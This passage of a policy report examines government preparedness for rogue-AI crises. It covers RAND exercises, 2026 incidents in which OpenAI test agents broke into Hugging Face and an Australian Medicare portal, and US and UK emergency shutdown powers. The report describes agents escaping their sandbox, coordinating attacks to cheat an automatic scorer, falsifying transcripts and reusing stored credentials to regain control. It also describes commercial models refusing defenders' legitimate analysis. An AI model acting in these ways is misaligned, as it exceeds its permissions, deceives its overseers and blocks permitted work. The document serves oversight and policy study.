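Four runs is a small sample, and a request that came up in only one of them may reflect a single persuasive player. Rich Girven of RAND reported that the organisation had held 52 runs of nine AI crisis scenarios within a year. These took more than 1,400 hours of players' time in total, but most of the programme concerned other crises.

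The scenario also shaped what the players wanted. Smith and colleagues say they chose to emphasise loss of control because its effects could be so large. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, gave a biological crisis to players, who asked for disease surveillance, early warning systems and better intelligence. People who spend two hours fighting a rogue AI will naturally ask for tools to fight one, so their requests can't show whether preparing for a rogue AI should be funded ahead of preparing for a pandemic.

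To find players, RAND invited people who worked on AI policy or national security, others who had shown an interest in AI, and people recommended by those it had already invited. Those who accepted were therefore partly self-selected and may have taken the danger more seriously than most officials would. RAND paid for the work partly with gifts from donors, including Open Philanthropy and the investor Jaan Tallinn, who also support other work on AI risk. It states that donors have no influence over its findings.

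The mix of departments may have affected the table even more. RAND lists invitations to the intelligence agencies and the departments responsible for defence, foreign affairs, the treasury and commerce, but doesn't mention the Department of Homeland Security, FEMA's parent. Security officials tend to discuss China and counterattacks, while an emergency manager might have asked about drinking water or pointed out that a plan for some of these problems already existed. The list of requests therefore probably understates how much of the response general capabilities would handle.

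Finally, the exercise recorded what players asked for, not whether it would work. Some entries are also the analysts' interpretation, because the notetakers included what the discussions only implied would be useful. Nobody had to find a hidden copy of an AI system or restore a water plant while agents attacked it, so players could ask for something that wouldn't work or overlook something that would. Companies may be better placed to run technical tests. *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, a Tom's Hardware article relaying Axios's reporting, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers now hold their own exercises, but in private.

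RAND planned to repeat the scenario with changes, such as letting players analyse and attribute the attack quickly. If groups with that ability made different decisions from groups without it, that would be better evidence that the ability was worth buying. A technical drill could go further by hiding harmless AI agents on a closed network and measuring how long a response team took to find them all.

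## How did existing arrangements handle the AI agent incidents of 2026?

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into other organisations' systems without anyone telling them to. The victims included Hugging Face and Services Australia, which runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Both responded much as they would have to any other cyber incident, so the two cases are a small test of general arrangements.

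None of the incidents was loss of control under the international report's definition, because OpenAI could stop the agents and did once it realised what they were doing. The damage was also minor. But the incidents involved mild versions of some tasks that a rogue AI would create, such as recognising that AI agents were the cause and making sure none were still running.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

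OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, using a test called ExploitGym. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, and had switched off some of the usual safeguards. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents got online on 8 July and took over parts of Hugging Face's internal systems between 11 and 13 July.

Two researchers from METR, which measures the abilities of AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on a shared board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI had accidentally given many of them impossible tasks. They sought Hugging Face's data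 to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could cheat.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, with an alarm system that uses AI to sort through security signals. It cut off the agents' access on 13 July, according to Dubach's summary of the company's later timeline. Its staff closed the flaws the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and began replacing passwords and keys. Schneier (2026) noted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed to be connected with the test.

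When Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, it knew that AI agents had carried it out but not which model they ran on. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) mentioned two possibilities: a commercial model that someone had tricked into ignoring its rules, or a freely available model with no restrictions. Neither was right, because most of the agents' work came from an unreleased model in OpenAI's own test.

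During the response, Hugging Face tried to use commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, but the models refused because their safety filters could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker. Staff then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that they could run on their own computers, and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Hugging Face advised other defenders to have such a model ready in advance. Doing so would also help against criminals who use AI agents, so this preparation belongs in a general cyber plan.

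The agents also got into Hugging Face's staff messaging system. OpenAI does not say they used it to follow the defenders' work, but a rogue AI with the same access could have done so. Defenders therefore have a practical reason to discuss a breach elsewhere.

It is less clear how much of the attack Hugging Face stopped. Wijk and colleagues found that activity against the company had dropped sharply by the morning of 12 July, a day before the cut-off. Many test runs had ended by then, including those of every agent the researchers identified as a central coordinator, and the remaining agents had found little that would help them cheat. Some agents continued into 13 July, so the cut-off still mattered, but the defenders had faced the full group at peak activity for no more than about a day.

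### How the two companies found the source

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alarm alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its own research systems. Its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel those credentials.

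Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them during its own response. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that this was when OpenAI realised both companies were investigating the same incident. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. Each company had part of the evidence, and they identified the source within a day of comparing it.

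OpenAI had the records of its own tests, so nobody had to prove that the agents were acting without human direction, which is the hardest part of attribution. Even those records had to be read with care. Wijk and colleagues estimated that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The falsifications they saw were small and were aimed at the automatic scorer, not human investigators. An AI system trying to hide from responders would have reason to falsify far more.

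In the companies' accounts, private firms detected, contained and traced the attack. Hugging Face reported it to law enforcement and hired outside forensic specialists. OpenAI names lawyers, the security firm CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood Research among those who helped it, but names no public agency. When OpenAI came forward on 21 July, it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

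Schneier, a security expert, asked why the authorities were not charging OpenAI under American computer crime law. He also pointed out that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have become an international crisis. The players in RAND's exercise reacted that way when they believed China was responsible. For five days in July, the public knew that AI agents had attacked an American company but not whose agents they were.

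### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents earlier. On 27 June, a security alarm led its staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were exchanging messages and probing the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal server, and investigators then found that agents had gained administrator control of it.

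OpenAI took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses it had found. It had a rebuilt server running within hours and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another way onto the internet.

The company repaired the damage quickly and reported the flaw to the software's maker, which would have been a good response to an ordinary server fault. But it left the source of the problem in place, because the managers responsible for incident response did not know how extensively the agents were cooperating. They put recovery before neutralising the threat, the reverse of the order that Gruetzemacher recommends. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warnings, and the company accepts that some early signals could have prompted an earlier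 response.

In a similar incident on 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left in storage, and used them to regain administrator control. The later agents could use these whether or not any copy of the earlier agents survived, so responders who look only for running copies of an AI system could miss this danger.

OpenAI began shutting down the tests on 20 July. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work that used the main model and closely related models. They then found another version with little traffic and shut it down on 29 July. OpenAI owned the computers, had the records and needed nobody's permission, yet it took nine days to shut down the last version. Outside responders searching several companies' data centres would have none of those advantages.

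OpenAI has since started adding a protocol for misbehaving AI systems to its existing incident response plan. The protocol is in effect a hazard-specific annex, with severity levels, named teams and rules about who may pause a system or approve its return. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

OpenAI also says its new monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Nobody outside the company has confirmed this. An earlier alert might not have been enough, because staff received alerts in June and early July and let the tests continue or restart. The 30-minute rule makes stopping the default when staff are unsure, so it is at least as important as the monitoring.

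### The Medicare statistics portal

On 18 June, during an internal test, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a Medicare portal that publishes statistics. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, OpenAI found that the agent had read internal program files and settings but found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

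Services Australia did not notice the breach. OpenAI discovered it while searching old test records after the Hugging Face attack, and had documented it by 12 August. OpenAI told the agency on 10 September, in an email to an inbox that receives security tips from the public. *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, published by Head Topics, reported that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive a week before the government learned of the breach.

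OpenAI attributed the month's delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later explained to Australia's parliamentary inquiry into AI why the company had told the government the way it did. He said staff had regarded the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact technical people, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

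The Australian response also began as a technical matter. The agency's cyber team found the email during a daily check of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived, and began testing its claim after the weekend. On 15 September, it confirmed the flaw, told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, and took the portal offline. The Directorate contacted OpenAI the next day. The responsible minister's advisers received a briefing on 17 September.

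The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about the incident until 19 September. A ministerial adviser had asked whether the agency had involved the institute, and the head of the agency's cyber team replied that it had first concentrated on getting the incident "nailed down from a cyber incident perspective".

His priorities were reasonable for a cyber incident. The agency had to check that the flaw was real, close it and look for signs of further access. It rated the breach as low impact, which accurately described the damage. But a rating based only on damage didn't reflect that an AI agent had done this without instructions, or that other agents might be doing the same elsewhere. The Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, soon treated the breach as something to raise with OpenAI's chief executive, although he agreed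 that its direct effects were small.

The slow escalation did no known harm because the agent had finished its work in June, but a similar delay would matter more during an attack. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said the time between someone detecting a software flaw and someone exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. An agency that reads urgent warnings once a day could therefore see one too late to prevent an attack.

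### What the Australian reviews found

Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach of the Medicare web portal in late September. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the government set up a taskforce to review how it handled cyber incidents involving AI, and the Australian Signals Directorate helped with a forensic investigation. The minister in charge asked for the data on the portal, which was an old system, to be moved to a better-protected one.

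The parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI on 6 October. Kwon apologised and agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not told it. He said the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). If many of those organisations were as unaware as Services Australia had been, general cyber defences were regularly missing these intrusions.

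OpenAI was still searching for other incidents. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), it was reviewing tests back to November 2025 and spending more than $500,000 a day on analysing the records. Kwon promised that the company would now notify victims immediately, even with incomplete information. As an example, he said OpenAI had recently told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. The reporting was faster, but the hack means that OpenAI's agents were still getting into government systems after the company had tightened its controls.

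The government later accepted all 18 recommendations of its rapid review, including mandatory reporting of AI incidents within a fixed time. Head Topics did not give the time limit, so it is unclear how much the rule would improve on the 12 weeks OpenAI took. The government also planned a new regulator and began considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent an AI system from breaking the law. The federal police told the inquiry that they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

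### The delays compared

Anthropic, another leading AI developer, disclosed similar incidents on 30 July. It said its Claude models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests that went back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic also searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for breaches of Australian government websites and told the inquiry that it had found none.

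The table separates the time that victims and governments took from the time that developers took. All dates are from 2026.

| Case | Interval | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Agents enter its systems until it cuts them off | 11–13 July | 2 days |
| Hugging Face | Agents enter its systems until OpenAI identifies them as its own | 11–20 July | 9 days |
| Hugging Face | OpenAI's June security alarm until it disables the test | 27 June–20 July | 23 days |
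| Medicare portal | Agent enters until OpenAI documents the breach | 18 June–12 August | About 8 weeks |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI documents the breach until it emails Services Australia | 12 August–10 September | About 4 weeks |
| Medicare portal | Email arrives until the cyber team sees it | 10–11 September | Almost 36 hours |
| Medicare portal | Email arrives until the portal goes offline | 10–15 September | 5 days |
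| Medicare portal | Email arrives until the AI Safety Institute hears | 10–19 September | 9 days |
| New South Wales | Hack until OpenAI alerts the state government | Before 6 October | Within 48 hours |
| Anthropic's breaches | Earliest breach until public disclosure | April–30 July | 3 to 4 months |

The longest delays occurred inside the developers, before any government knew about the incidents. A perfect Australian crisis plan would have saved at most nine days of the 13 weeks between the breach and when the AI Safety Institute heard about it. A reporting deadline for developers could have saved about four weeks. The other eight weeks passed before OpenAI found the breach, and only better monitoring would have shortened them.

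### Did ordinary cyber response work?

Supporters of general plans can point to the attack on Hugging Face. A security panel at the training organisation SANS heard that nothing in the attack was new. The company's staff contained it in a weekend without knowing who was behind it, using the same methods they would have used against a human intruder. The Medicare breach also supports spending on general security, because the portal was outdated and was not monitored closely enough. Better monitoring would also have helped against criminals and foreign spies.

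Hugging Face could remove the agents from its own systems but could not switch them off. OpenAI's agents kept running for another week, and on 19 July some of them were breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure. General cyber response dealt with the damage, but the agents stopped only because OpenAI eventually noticed.

A modest addition to the general plan might have shortened that week's delay. When Hugging Face reported an attack by unidentified AI agents, a government office could have asked the leading developers to check whether any of their systems had contacted the company. OpenAI had the records, and comparing a few credentials later settled the question within a day. The office would have needed a list of contacts and someone assigned to call them, a much smaller commitment than a separate command structure.

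The incidents provide less evidence about a rogue AI that its developer could not stop. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). The agents were trying to pass a test, and many of them stopped when their runs ended. Hugging Face's success therefore doesn't show that the same methods would work against agents that kept returning from computers nobody could identify. OpenAI's failures also don't show that governments need a separate plan, because OpenAI could have avoided most of them by stopping its tests in June.

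## Who could order an AI system shut down, and who would carry it out?

OpenAI's agents stopped in July 2026 because OpenAI switched them off. A government would need its own powers to order a shutdown if a developer refused to act, acted too slowly or could no longer reach every copy of its system. It would also need people who could carry out the order, or at least check that someone else had done so.

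The United States has several emergency laws that might each cover part of the problem, and Britain has one very broad law. Both countries have public bodies that study AI or respond to cyberattacks, but most of these can only advise private companies.

### American emergency powers

An American president has no general power to close a private business in an emergency. In 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress or the Constitution. A president who wanted to close a data centre would therefore look for a statute, and the table lists the main candidates. None was written with AI in mind, so the last column is an interpretation of their wording, not settled law.

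| Law | What it permits | Main condition | Does it reach a private data centre or model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stafford Act | Federal money, staff and supplies | President declares an emergency or major disaster | No |
| Communications Act, section 706 (radio) | Closing or taking over radio stations | Proclaimed national emergency | Only its wireless links |
| Communications Act, section 706 (wire) | Closing or taking over wire facilities | Proclaimed war or threat of war | Probably its cables; its computers are doubtful |
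| Federal Power Act, section 215A | Orders to owners, operators and users of the grid | President identifies a grid security emergency | Perhaps its power supply, to protect the grid |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Blocking transactions and freezing property with a foreign interest | Declared emergency over a largely foreign threat | Only with a foreign connection |
| Defense Production Act | Priority for government orders; allocation of goods, services and facilities | A need of national defence | Arguably |

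The Stafford Act is the easiest to invoke but the least useful against the AI system itself. A president can declare an emergency whenever federal help is needed to save lives or avert a catastrophe, and can do so without a governor's request if the response is mainly a federal responsibility. Trump did this for the whole country in March 2020. A "major disaster" declaration unlocks more aid, but it covers only natural catastrophes and fires, floods and explosions from any cause, so a cyberattack that only stopped computers would not qualify. Either declaration lets FEMA provide generators and shelters, but neither gives it the right to enter a data centre and turn it off.

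Section 706 of the Communications Act comes closest to an off switch for the internet. The president may close radio stations, which would probably include phone masts and satellite links, in a proclaimed national emergency. Closing wire communication facilities, which would presumably include fibre-optic cables, requires the president to proclaim a war or a threat of war. Congress had telephones and telegraphs in mind. A government lawyer could argue that a data centre is also a wire facility, because the Act's definition includes equipment incidental to transmission, but an AI data centre mostly computes rather than transmits. Cutting its cables would leave the agents running but unable to get out, which might be enough to contain them.

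Section 215A of the Federal Power Act, which Congress added in 2015, lets the energy secretary issue emergency orders without notice or a hearing once the president has identified a grid security emergency in writing. The orders last up to 15 days, and the secretary can renew them if the president finds that the emergency continues. The law applies to physical attacks on the grid, geomagnetic storms, electromagnetic pulses and malicious acts using electronic communication. It is unclear whether software that nobody directs can commit a malicious act. The order must also protect or restore the grid. The secretary would have a good case for cutting electricity to a data centre if AI agents running there were attacking power stations, but the section would not help if they were emptying bank accounts.

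The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, on which most American sanctions rest, applies to threats that come wholly or substantially from abroad. A president could use it to stop an American cloud company from renting computers to a foreign customer whose account AI agents had taken over. It would be harder to use against an American company's model running in the United States. The Act also makes an exception for the exchange of "informational materials", which federal judges partly relied on in 2020 when they blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. A developer might argue that the exception also covers a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

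The Defense Production Act of 1950 looks the most promising on paper. It defines national defence broadly enough to include emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure, and the Commerce Department's rules for allocation orders let the department prohibit the use of particular facilities. But the law is meant to steer scarce goods towards defence needs, and a court might not let the government use it to close a facility for being dangerous. It would be better suited to making a cloud company put responders' work ahead of other customers'. The government can't use it to conscript engineers, because it excludes employment contracts. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the Act's information-gathering powers to make AI developers report on their largest models. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and most of the Act's powers lapse unless Congress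 renews them.

Police and prosecutors can also act without an emergency by getting a warrant from a judge to search or seize computers. Since 2016, a single warrant has been able to cover hacked machines in many parts of the country. The Justice Department announced in January 2025 that the FBI had used such warrants to delete Chinese spying software from about 4,200 American computers whose owners mostly didn't know they were infected. This is the nearest existing practice to removing a rogue AI from private machines. To get a warrant, though, investigators have to show probable cause that someone committed a crime.

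The American government would therefore have more legal options before it identified the cause of the attack than afterwards. A president who suspected China could proclaim a threat of war, impose sanctions and call the attack malicious. Each of those steps would be harder to defend once investigators established that nobody was directing the agents. In RAND's exercise, the players learned this at the start of the second turn, when they most wanted to shut things down.

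### The FBI and CISA in a cyber incident

Presidential Policy Directive 41, which Obama issued in July 2016, assigns the lead roles in a significant cyber incident, meaning one likely to cause demonstrable harm to interests such as national security, the economy or public safety. The FBI leads threat response, which means investigating, identifying the attacker and looking for ways to disrupt the attack. The Department of Homeland Security leads asset response, which means helping victims protect their systems, limit the damage and recover. Its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) now does this work. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence coordinates intelligence. For each significant incident, the agencies form a unified coordination group, and a committee run by National Security Council staff handles policy.

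This arrangement suits a rogue AI better than FEMA's prevention mission area does. An event on a computer network can be a cyber incident even if no terrorist, or no person, is behind it. The directive also assigns responsibility for dealing with the source of an attack and with the damage to different agencies, each with its own skills.

It is less clear how the agencies would treat the developer. Obama's directive treats the attacker and the victim as separate parties, and it leaves a private victim in charge of its own network. When an AI system escapes its developer's control, the developer may be a victim, a suspect and the only party that understands the system. The FBI might want to seize the company's servers as evidence while CISA might want the company's engineers to keep working on them. A coordination group could resolve such a dispute. But the directive created no new power over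 private companies, so if the developer refused to cooperate, officials would have to rely on the statutes in the table.

### The order that took two models offline

The Trump administration made Anthropic withdraw two AI models a month before the Hugging Face attack. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models*, Anthropic received an export control directive late on 12 June 2026 to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic said the directive effectively forced it to disable both models for all customers, which it did the same day.

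The government was not responding to a loss of control. Anthropic understood that officials believed someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but said they had given only verbal evidence of a narrow technique. The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable* quotes the company as saying that other publicly available models could find the same minor software flaws without a bypass.

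The case shows that a federal order can take a leading model away from the public within hours, provided the company complies. It also shows that export controls, the tool available, are poorly suited to stopping a rogue AI, because they govern who may receive a technology. The directive barred even Anthropic's own foreign employees from using the models, but its terms could have let American staff keep running them. Such an order cuts off users, but a rogue AI could operate without them.

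Anthropic and some of its usual allies objected to the process, not to the idea of such a power. The company told the government that officials should be able to block unsafe deployments under a transparent statutory process grounded in technical facts. Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, wanted such decisions insulated from "impulse and political favoritism". The suspicion of favouritism was plausible because the Pentagon had recently labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to allow some military uses of its models. Companies that regard such a power as a political weapon may sue when a government needs their quick cooperation.

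### The AI Kill Switch bill

In July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed a dedicated AI shutdown power, according to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. Their bill would require developers to keep the technical ability to restrict, slow or shut down their models. After an incident that met the bill's definitions, the homeland security secretary could order developers to use that ability, acting through CISA and consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

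The company would carry out the government's order, as the government would have no way to shut the system down itself. The company would have to act as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and records, and confirm what it had done. Officials could check with audits and on-site inspections. The order would have to be proportionate, so it might begin by reducing the system's computing power or disabling one capability. A company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and could later go to a federal appeals court, but the restrictions would stay in force in the meantime. Defying an emergency order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

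Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) sets out the case against the bill. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, thought it very unlikely that the government could use such a law quickly enough to deal with a cyber intrusion. He also feared that companies would treat the legal requirements as sufficient and stop competing to be safer. His point about speed is a good one, because Hugging Face cut off the agents after two days, and federal officials would have needed to identify OpenAI before sending it an order. His worry about competition applies more to the bill's standing requirements than to the emergency power, which Congress could pass separately.

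The bill's definitions raise a problem that Thierer didn't mention. A company would be covered only if it operated the system, offered it to outside users and earned at least $500 million a year from it. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased model, which seems to fall outside that description. Anadolu also notes that the emergency provisions generally concern behaviour outside controlled testing. An order to a developer also doesn't cover a copy running on somebody else's computers, the case that most clearly separates a rogue AI from a faulty product. To shut down that copy, the government would also need power over cloud companies and data centres.

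When Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, it had to pass both chambers and get the president's signature. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’* reported in October that Trump has since ruled out federal AI regulation, so the bill is unlikely to become law while he is president.

### Britain's emergency powers

Ministers in Britain could do much more under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. Under Part 2, an emergency includes any event that threatens serious damage to human welfare, for example by killing people or disrupting supplies of money, food, water or energy. The cause doesn't matter, so an attack by an AI system that no person directed would count. The government can then make emergency regulations, which may do almost anything an Act of Parliament could, including confiscating or destroying property. On that wording, ministers could order a British data centre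 to switch off.

Emergency regulations must be urgently needed and proportionate, and existing law must be inadequate or too slow. Parliament has to approve them within seven days, and they lapse after 30 days. The King normally makes the regulations on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can make them alone if waiting would cause serious delay.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank, argued in September 2025 that the government lacks "the necessary powers" to intervene in an AI crisis. In *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, Whittaker summarises CLTR's proposals that ministers should be able to demand information from AI companies, direct their actions and restrict access to their models during a crisis, and that companies should have to report serious incidents. TIME suggested that a law based on these proposals could be a model for other countries with limited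 jurisdiction over the big developers.

Ministers could legally close a data centre in Britain in an emergency, but they may lack the time and information to do it well. Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is available only when an emergency has begun or is about to begin, so officials can't use it in advance to find out which data centres run which models. They would also have to draft the regulations during the crisis. Ministers relied on public health law and a new Act for Covid-19 instead of using Part 2, so no one has experience of making it work. Emergency regulations would also have little effect on a developer in California with no staff or computers in Britain.

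That last limit may be why diplomacy matters more for Britain than for the United States. If a model is running in Virginia, a British minister's best option may be to call someone who can stop it. A second CLTR report, which Longterm Wiki lists under December 2025, is about strengthening Britain's voice in international discussions of AI.

The government has said little about how it would coordinate a response. In February 2026, a member of Parliament asked what mechanisms existed to coordinate preparedness across government for loss of control. The AI minister's written answer of 5 March, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), described research by the AI Security Institute and a fund of up to £27 million for work on making AI systems follow human goals. Narayan said the government would legislate where evidence showed serious gaps. He named no coordination mechanism, although a small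 one existed. The science department had set up a Central AI Risk Function in 2023 to work with the institute on reducing the likelihood and impact of AI risks, according to the House of Lords Library. Narayan either did not regard that office as a mechanism for emergencies or left out the most relevant part of the answer.

### Attempts to add a British off switch

Members of both houses have tried to fill the gap through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which extends Britain's cyber security rules to more companies. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* describes an amendment by the Labour MP Alex Sobel, which 11 MPs supported in May 2026. It would have let a minister turn off data centres or AI systems that posed a catastrophic risk. Operators would have had to install shutdown equipment, hold regular exercises, and take safety measures before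 resuming after a shutdown. They could have challenged an order in the High Court.

An important difference between Sobel's approach and Lieu and Moran's is what a shutdown order would stop. An order to a data centre would stop any model running there, including a stolen copy of someone else's model. It would also stop everything else in the building, which may include systems a hospital needs to stay open.

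Ministers didn't endorse Sobel's amendment, and they resisted a similar one from the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones. Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* quotes the government's reply, "Britain cannot simply turn AI off". This is true, because the most capable models are American or Chinese and run largely abroad, but it is a weaker argument against a power over British data centres. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reports the related objection that British firms would also have to become less dependent on foreign technology. A country whose hospitals and banks rely on a foreign model could harm itself badly by cutting it off.

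The government's position then shifted. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported on 4 September that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threatened national security. On 19 October, ministers tabled their own amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment is meant to help understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with detailed rules to follow after consultation.

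In a critical opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) reads the new clause much more broadly. On her reading, if an energy company or data centre used a foreign model, the developer could count as a critical supplier, and the government could inspect the developer, require tests and impose sanctions. Smith complains that Parliament would have little more than one day, 26 October, to examine the clause. She also warns that such rules could make developers slower to release models in Britain.

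Even on Smith's reading, these are mainly powers to inspect and test before an emergency or to investigate after one. They would address the CLTR's complaint about information but would not give a minister a quick way to stop a running system, which was the purpose of the amendments the government had resisted.

### Incident reports in California

California has brought AI into its general emergency system through incident reporting. Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. The office also coordinates the state's response to earthquakes and wildfires.

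The law requires developers to report loss of control of a frontier model, or theft of or tampering with a model's weights, if it causes death or injury. They must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, and any case where a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. Developers have 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer.

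The law requires developers to tell an emergency office about events it would otherwise have no way to see. Large developers must also send it regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in using their own models internally. Those summaries could be valuable, since the 2026 incidents began inside the companies.

However, most of the incidents in 2026 might not have been reportable. Nobody died or was hurt at Hugging Face or in the Medicare breach, so a lawyer would have to argue that the agents had deceived their developer in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe, and the company makes that judgement first. The fifteen-day reporting deadline is also long when agents spend two days in a victim's network. The emergency office can receive a report but can't order a company to act on it. Its duty officer would have to know whom to call next, and it isn't obvious who that would be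 in Washington.

### The nuclear model

The United States has had a standing team of specialists to call in a radiation emergency for about half a century. In 1974 an extortionist claimed to have hidden a nuclear bomb in Boston. The threat was a hoax, but the government created the team soon after its attempt to search for the bomb went badly. The team is now called the Nuclear Emergency Support Team and belongs to the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that looks after nuclear weapons.

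Most of the team's members are scientists, engineers and technicians who work at the national laboratories and go on call for emergencies. They can search for radioactive material from vans and aircraft, advise on disabling a device, forecast where fallout will drift, and trace material to its origin. They train with the agencies they would help.

The team doesn't run the response. The FBI leads the search for a terrorist device, other specialists make it safe, and FEMA and the states look after the people affected. A county that finds radiation at a scrapyard can ask for a regional team without adopting a separate command system. An annex should work the same way, giving responders specialist help without changing who is in command.

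The specialists have also been useful in emergencies other than the kind they were set up to handle. In 1978 they searched northern Canada for pieces of a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor on board, and after the Fukushima accident in 2011 the Energy Department sent staff to Japan to measure radiation from the air. An AI team might likewise spend most of its time on criminal attacks and faulty products.

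Two advantages of the nuclear team would be hard to reproduce for AI. Its members work at government-owned laboratories, because the government built the weapons. The people who best understand an AI model work for the company that made it. The government also strictly controls nuclear material and has detectors for it, so the team knows what it is looking for and is allowed to stop people from having it. No comparable control exists over AI models, and some developers publish theirs for anyone to copy.

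### Candidates for an AI team

No public body has both the nuclear team's technical knowledge and a recognised role in an emergency response, though several have part of what would be needed.

| Candidate | What it can do now | Power over a private AI company | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA | Help victims contain a cyberattack and recover | Very little; its emergency directives bind only federal civilian agencies | Experts on AI models |
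| FBI | Investigate, preserve evidence, seize or clean computers | Search and seizure, with a warrant | Experts on AI models; a suspect |
| CAISI | Test models and develop standards | None; developers cooperate voluntarily | Staff on call for emergencies |
| UK AI Security Institute | Test models and study ways to keep them under control | None in statute | A formal role in crises |
| Developers' staff | Read the records, recognise the system, switch it off | Their employer's own systems only | Independence; access to copies elsewhere |
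| METR and similar evaluators | Examine what agents did and why | None; they work by invitation | Numbers, and any public duty to respond |

A supporter of general plans would naturally choose CISA, which already leads asset response, has contacts at power and water companies, and would issue the orders under Lieu and Moran's bill. But CISA lost roughly a third of its staff in 2025. It might struggle to respond to a large conventional attack, let alone one that required skills it had never hired for.

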